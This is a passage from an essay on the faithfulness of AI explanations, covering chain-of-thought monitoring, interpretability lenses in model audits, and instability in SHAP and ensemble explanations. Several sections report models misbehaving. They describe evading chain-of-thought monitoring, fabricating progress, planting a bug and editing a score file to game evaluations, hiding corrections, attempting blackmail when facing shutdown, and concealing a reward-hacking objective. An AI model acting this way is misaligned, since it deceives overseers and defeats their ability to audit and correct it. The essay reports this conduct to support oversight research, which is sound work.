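An average can also hide the cases an evaluator cares about most. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The results also depend on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler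 possibility is that the answer is a summary that leaves out many things, including the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the measure itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper, which tested three small models, also warns that a mention can mislead, since the hint may have had no effect on the model's reasoning. It is fair to distinguish omissions from false statements, because an account that omits a hint may contain only true steps, whereas the account of carrying the 1 contains a step that the internal evidence doesn't support. But if the hint decided the answer, an evaluator who relies on an account that omits it will still misjudge what the model would do without it.

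Chains of thought could still help evaluators catch serious misbehaviour. Young mentions an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be informative without exactly matching the model's computation, as long as it changes noticeably when the model is doing something unsafe.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, does worse on this weaker requirement than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (2026) reports that it has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's system card, the longer report on its safety tests, calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

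OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The lower count is reassuring only if the flags don't depend much on the chain of thought. If the flagging system reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, a model that writes fewer incriminating things there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI released the model with additional monitoring and concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

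### Words read from the activations

Anthropic has been using one such approach in its own audits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer changes the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

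J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(chosen layer)

Here h stands for the activations. This is the plain gradient again, but taken with respect to activations inside the network instead of input features, and averaged over many contexts. Multiplying the activations by J, then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word, gives a score for every word or word fragment the model can write. The highest-scoring words are those the activations incline the model to write, now or later, even if it never writes them.

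The paper applies the lens to transcripts from audits of Claude models. In each of these examples, the words add something that the model's visible text did not make clear:

| Model | What the model did | Words near the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored invented search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, and reported made-up progress | fake, injection, fraud |
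| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a bug in some code, so added one and presented it as a discovery | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited the file containing a performance score instead of improving the performance | manipulation, realistic |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | hiding, secret |

The Opus 4.5 case shows how internal evidence can change an evaluator's interpretation. From the output alone, she might suspect that the model was covering up bad news about its maker. The internal evidence suggests that it had recognised the search results as an attempt to manipulate it. That wouldn't excuse the made-up progress, but it would be a different fault and would probably need a different remedy.

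The evaluator could tell without a lens that Opus 4.6 was cheating when it edited a score file. The lens's words are evidence about whether the model did it knowingly or by mistake, but they are less conclusive than they look. A model writing a fake bug has to represent the idea of a fake, whatever its attitude to deception. In the last case, "hiding" appeared before the tool returned its wrong result. The paper attributes this to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private. An evaluator who saw only the list of words could have mistaken the wording of the instructions for the model's intention.

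Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learned an executive was about to shut it down and was also having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed from the activations the directions associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

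The model's stated reasoning and its internals mostly agreed, since it openly said it was being tested. But an evaluator could no longer treat its clean record of 0 out of 180 as a reliable guide to how it would behave if it believed the threat was real. She also couldn't treat 7 per cent as the true rate, because removing these directions may have affected other parts of the model's processing. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often writing that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

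### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to include findings like these in assessments of their models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. The card also reports that the model doesn't always state its awareness of being tested or its reasoning about being graded.

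This evidence weakens the innocent explanation that the model didn't understand what it was doing when it took the reckless actions. In the same summary, Anthropic still rates Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all earlier Claude models.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has separate parts on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and on suppressing that awareness inside the model. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of outside notes on the card, reports private thoughts about being tested in about 29 per cent of the audit transcripts. An evaluator who counted only explicit statements would therefore have underestimated how often the model took its situation for a test. According to the notes, when evaluators started the model off on an action that would compromise safety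 research, it continued in 7 to 12 per cent of cases, and its reasoning was unfaithful in 65 per cent of those cases.

### Disagreement between internal accounts

Methods for reading a model's internals don't always agree, which makes it harder to settle such questions with internal evidence. An experiment on a model with a known secret shows this disagreement. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned, for instance, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it kept adding chocolate and learned not to reveal why.

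The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's responses, even when the question was arithmetic. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the secret objective. The logit lens, an older method that assumes every layer represents words in the same way, showed neither word even in the model with the secret objective. An evaluator who used only the logit lens might have concluded that there was nothing to find. She can have some confidence in the Jacobian lens here because Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the conversation format.

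Even one method can produce results that appear to conflict. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model replied "Chocolate". In the graph by Lindsey and colleagues, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the influence came from features active in any recipe. The size of the contributions suggested that the secret objective hardly mattered, but when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Both results can be right, for the same reason that a gradient and an attribution against a baseline can. A small contribution can decide the outcome when the alternatives are close.

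Lindsey and colleagues also found that models often reach an answer by several paths at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while another went straight from Dallas to Austin. One researcher could report that the model reasoned in two steps and another that it used a memorised shortcut, and both would be describing part of what happened.

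### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of an internal explanation would leave only one standing. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a logical operation on two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including these two:

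(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both always give the same result but use different intermediate steps. An explanation of the network has to specify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else has been removed. They found 85, and each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Separately, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

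As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm approach. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to do several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four operations.

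These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different if one contains a single extra connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so researchers soon run out of new cases that might expose a wrong explanation. A language model has an almost endless supply of inputs, but more inputs may not be enough to rule out the wrong explanations. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

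Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also give the main reply to their result, that an explanation needn't be the only valid one if it lets people predict and control what the model does. They cite an earlier dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can misrepresent how a model works by activating normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues answered that their explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

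This reply works for some of an evaluator's questions. If she wants to know whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, she can suppress that awareness and count the blackmail attempts, without first finding out which of many circuits carries it. The reply works less well if she wants to know what the model was trying to do. Two explanations may predict the same behaviour in every test while only one of them includes a secret objective, much as two credit models can give the same decisions on every past applicant for different reasons. She does have one advantage over the developer choosing between credit models, which is that she has a single model and can keep testing it on new inputs until the explanations make different predictions.

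### What auditors did with access to the internals

The best evidence on human evaluators comes from Marks and colleagues, who gave the model with the secret objective to four teams of auditors without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its responses, while the successful teams also had its weights and training data.

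The exercise shows that outsiders can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed. The successful teams could search the training data, which contained documents describing the biases. An evaluator outside the developer would rarely have that data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

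The researchers who later succeeded with the same model using the Jacobian lens had an easier task in one respect, because they already knew the secret and so looked for "reward" and "bias". An auditor who didn't know it would have had to pick those words out of a long list that also included "chat" and "assistant". Lindsey and colleagues likewise say they had a clear guess about what they would find when they examined unfaithful reasoning. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. For the rest, an evaluator may have little evidence besides the model's own account and its behaviour.

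An auditor can also raise a false alarm. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks by first reading synthetic documents about cheating and then practising on real coding problems. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" were prominent in its activations after it had read the documents, before practice had rewarded any cheating. An evaluator who saw them at that point might have caught a problem early, or might have mistaken what the model had read for what it was disposed to do. The four teams' exercise can't show how often auditors raise false alarms, because the only model they examined did have something to hide.

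## Making explanations agree

The people in the earlier studies had to deal with conflicting explanations themselves, but developers can also try to remove the disagreement before anyone sees it. They can average out the randomness in one explanation method, train a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it, or merge several explanations into one. Each approach has a drawback that the reader of the final explanation may not notice.

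### One method run five times

SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as absent, and its common versions take these values from a background sample of real records, so a different sample can produce a different explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept the trained model and the input the same, drew five random background samples of 100 records each, and compared all ten pairs of the five resulting explanations for each prediction.

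A neural network put one loan applicant's chance of being a bad credit risk at 94 per cent. The top three features were the loan amount, existing loans and the length of the loan in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The table gives results for the same type of network on three datasets:

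| Dataset | People | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

The figures for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, may overstate the problem for refused applicants. Only 6.7 per cent of these borrowers had serious trouble repaying, so the network probably rated most of them low risk, and a lender would have approved them. Their attributions may be small and close together, so slight changes in the values can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their finding that explanations in this dataset were sometimes less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. They don't report separate figures for applicants a lender would refuse.

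The amount of disagreement also depended on the measure. By one common measure, the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, the share of pairs that disagreed rounded to 0 per cent. When the researchers compared the top three features instead, 10 to 65 per cent of pairs on Give Me Some Credit disagreed, depending on the model and on how they chose the background records.

Much of this contrast comes from the thresholds. The researchers counted a pair as disagreeing if it differed by more than a randomised comparison would produce. For ten features, their formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, but a typical run on Give Me Some Credit was within about 0.01 of the explanation that used all the training data, so the distance measure could hardly have detected any disagreement there. The threshold for the top three was so low that a single changed feature exceeded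 it, even if the third and fourth features only swapped places. The share of pairs with a different top feature is easier to interpret because it needs no threshold.

### What averaging removes

If the runs are independent and each attribution has a random error with standard deviation σ, the error in the average of n runs is

σ / √n

Four runs halve the error, and 16 runs cut it to a quarter.

One experiment by Hwang and colleagues comes close to testing averaging. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so SHAP can try every combination of present and absent features, and nearly all the randomness should come from the background sample. Averaging 16 runs with 100 records each is then almost the same as one run with 1,600 records. When the researchers used 1,600 records, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49 to 19 per cent.

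Averaging over 16 times as many runs should cut the random error to a quarter, but the order of two nearly equal features is still hard to settle. Suppose their true contributions are 0.050 and 0.048, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. Averaging 100 runs reduces the error in the difference to 0.001, which is still half the true gap. Reporting that the features matter about equally would be more sensible.

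Averaging explanations over repeated runs takes time, though perhaps not much for a lender that explains only its refusals. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that speed, 16 runs for one refused applicant would take under three minutes.

A lender could also get the same explanation every time by fixing the random seed, but this would only repeat one run's error. Hwang and colleagues tried another way to stabilise explanations, replacing the random records with 100 representative points found by a clustering algorithm. The explanations then barely changed between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, their top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for random samples. The researchers note that this isn't necessarily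 an error, because the clustered points define a different comparison group. Still, a lender can't assume that stable explanations match those it would get using its full training data.

Averaging also does nothing about method disagreement, which doesn't come from random error.

### Training a model for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanation methods. During training, they penalise the model both for wrong predictions and for disagreement between two explanations of each prediction:

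loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × [1 − μs − (1 − μ)p]

Here p is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of attributions, and s is the correlation between their rankings. A higher λ puts more weight on agreement, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The paper's text describes the term as a measure of disagreement, but the printed formula adds the correlations instead of subtracting them, which would reward disagreement.

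The researchers use both correlations because either can be misleading on its own. Two explanations can contain almost the same numbers but rank features with similar scores differently, or they can have the same ranking but very different numbers.

Training adjusts the model in small steps, so the explanations must change smoothly with the model. The researchers chose the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. They then trained small neural networks on three datasets and measured agreement on new cases. For California Housing, they report that the share of feature pairs put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent for the two methods used in training, and from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training. Two random rankings would agree on 50 per cent of pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME had initially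 agreed only slightly more often than chance.

The gain in agreement cost some accuracy. These are the results with λ at 0.5 and μ at 0.75:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model, which people can understand without any explanation method. Training for agreement removed almost none of the network's advantage over the linear model on Bank Marketing, but half of it on California Housing. With λ at 0.75, the network was less than one percentage point ahead. In one setting that used only the ordinary correlation, it fell behind the linear model, with an accuracy of 80.3 per cent.

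### Agreement without faithfulness

Two explanations can agree and both be wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether their training had produced agreement by making the explanations uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which can't help predict anything, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared among an explanation's top five. Ranking the features at random would put one there more than 98 per cent of the time.

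Training for agreement reduced the figure in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and explanation method. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it fell from 43.1 to 0.1 per cent. But on California Housing it rose for five of the six methods, including SHAP, where it went from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that their training does not corrupt the explanations. This is reasonable for the other two datasets but less so for California Housing, which also lost the most accuracy.

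The test can rule out absurd explanations, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. A network can pick up chance patterns in random features, and an explanation that lists such a feature would then be correct. An explanation could also leave out every random feature and still give the real ones the wrong weights.

Another possibility is that the training makes the model itself simpler. In a linear model, the slope at the input, which the plain gradient reports, equals the average slope that integrated gradients uses. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks became closer to linear as λ increased. But when they made other networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small, agreement hardly improved.

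Linearity may not be enough to make explanations agree. The earlier model f = 3a + b is linear, but its gradient is (3, 1) and its integrated-gradients attribution against a zero baseline is (3, 5), because integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline.

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that agreement between explanation methods can serve as a sanity check, because the choice of method then matters less. The choice does matter less when the methods agree, but training for agreement weakens the check. After training a model until the methods agree, a developer would expect agreement whether or not the pattern they show is real. The researchers also leave open whether people would make better judgements about a model trained this way.

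### Merging several explanations

A developer who doesn't want to change the model can average the explanations instead. In the two-feature model, the attributions (3, 5) and (3, −1) average to (3, 2). This is the correct attribution against a third baseline, b = 3, because moving b from 3 to 5 adds 2 to the output. But the original baselines were zero and the average applicant, and nobody asked for a comparison with b = 3. An applicant who reads the averaged explanation will think b helped her, although it counted against her in the comparison with the average applicant.

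An average of two methods that measure different things is even harder to interpret. The gradient (3, 1) and the attribution against zero (3, 5) average to (3, 3), which makes the two features seem equally important. But the average, like the gradient, depends on the units. If b is measured in tens, the average becomes (3, 7.5), and b seems more than twice as important.

Averaging explanations across models can be appropriate if the models also make the decision together. For the same applicant, the attributions against a baseline of zero from the models 3a + b and 8a average to (5.5, 2.5). This explanation is correct if a lender scores applicants with the average of the two models, 5.5a + 0.5b. If the lender uses only 8a, the averaged explanation attributes 2.5 to b, which played no part in the decision. It also hides the difference between the models, which a developer choosing between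 them would want to see.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) combines feature importances from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and neural networks. Its preliminary results suggest that this could make an application more trustworthy. The faithfulness of the combined explanation depends on whether those models also make the decision together.

Other researchers replace the simple average with a weighted one. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses weights ωᵢ for the attributions φᵢ from several methods,

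φ = Σ ωᵢφᵢ

so that the result scores better on measures of faithfulness and robustness. Robustness here means that the explanation doesn't change much when the input changes slightly. Pirie, in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, proposes a method called AGREE that weights explanations by their robustness.

Robustness is a risky basis for the weights, because a method that listed the same features for every applicant would be perfectly robust but uninformative. Adding faithfulness helps, but then the developer has to choose a measure of it. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which the method that came first on one popular measure often came last on another. Weighting explanations to resolve their disagreement can therefore lead to a disagreement about the weights.

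*NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) compares several ways of combining explanations, again on computed measures. No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have compared how merged and single explanations affect people's trust or decisions. The teachers in the study of university courses rated a combined summary as plausible, but they had no single-method summary to compare it with. In a thesis by Elahi (2023), participants assessed cars and then saw predictions from single models and from an ensemble of five, sometimes with LIME and SHAP explanations. The ensemble increased trust, but it combined models rather than explanations.

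Professionals may prefer to keep different explanations separate. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular clinicians, eight of whom wanted a combination of explanation types. One suggested showing SHAP by default, with counterfactual explanations a click away when a case needed more detail. Keeping the two separate avoids the problems of averaging explanations that address different questions. However, the interviews recorded only the clinicians' stated preferences and did not test whether such combinations improved their decisions.

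### Reporting the spread

Hwang and colleagues argue that people who use SHAP should run it several times and report how much the results vary. They illustrate this with the applicant whose top three features changed completely:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
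| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

A developer would learn from this table that one run isn't enough. The applicant would learn that any of three features might have mattered most, which doesn't help her much in deciding what to change before she applies again. Much of this variation is sampling error that the lender could reduce with more runs, so it makes more sense to do that first and report only the variation that remains. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to communicate the spread to non-experts.

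Existing experiments with people concern other kinds of uncertainty. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) showed some participants counterfactual explanations that gave a range instead of a single value. Only these explanations made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. This suggests that a range needn't discourage people from relying on the AI. But the ranges did not show how much an explanation varied from run to run, and relying on the AI more helps only when the AI is right.

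Two other studies tested the effects of showing people uncertainty about predictions. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected drivers to trust and rely on the estimates less when they were shown as ranges. The results only partly supported this, and the effects varied with how the uncertainty was shown. In *Why not both?* (2023), estimates of the model's uncertainty were enough to improve people's performance, while explanations improved their understanding of the model. Neither result shows what people would do if they learned that the explanation itself was uncertain.

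### Keeping a set of explanations

If several explanations are defensible, a developer could keep them all. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proposes a "Rashomon Explanation", a set of explanations that are all close to the truth and all support accurate predictions:

{ E such that d(E, E_S) ≤ θ and f_E is in the Rashomon set }

Here E_S is the true explanation, d is the distance from it, θ is the margin allowed, and f_E is the model that uses explanation E as part of its input. Li's "true" explanation describes how features relate to outcomes in the data, so an explanation can be accurate in this sense and still misdescribe what a lender's existing model does.

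In Li's system, one language model writes explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are wrong. To get varied explanations, the system starts from differently worded instructions and hides a random fifth of the features in each round. Li supports the link between explanation and accuracy with a test on simulated credit scores, in which a language model's typical error fell from 5.97 points without an explanation to 3.36 with a slightly inaccurate one and 0.81 with the true formula.

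The system merges its explanations into one final account, so the reader doesn't get a set, despite the name. Li proves that any explanation simpler than the model can fail if the mix of cases shifts towards cases the explanation gets wrong. This is an argument against relying on one explanation, but it seems to apply equally to a merged one. "Useful" in the title means useful for prediction, and Li leaves what people think of the explanations to future work.

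### Stating the choices behind an explanation

Sarpong and Commey don't try to make explanations agree. They argue that an attribution's dependence on its baseline is correct behaviour, and becomes a failure only when researchers don't state the baseline or present the result as the only valid one. They propose a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution:

- About the question: the model and the output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
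- About the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling scheme, the method's mathematical guarantees, and the approximation error, including random seeds.
- About the evidence: a check that the explanation depends on what the model has learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known problems that may apply.

In one example, a report on a credit model states that it compares applicants with 1,000 records from the training data, and warns that income is correlated with the debt-to-income ratio. A reader could use this to work out why another report on the same model gives different attributions.

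The same example lists the calculation as exact, with "no sampling error". That is true for a given set of 1,000 records, but another 1,000 could give slightly different attributions, as the experiments with repeated runs of SHAP showed. A lender that filled in the checklist this way would leave out a source of disagreement that the checklist is meant to reveal. The lender should also report how much the attributions change with a new sample.

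Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist for authors and reviewers but report no test of it with readers. A loan applicant is unlikely to read ten technical items, but a lender could briefly state the baseline in her refusal letter, for example "compared with the average applicant". She would then know which question the letter answers, though researchers would still have to test whether this helps her decide what to do next.
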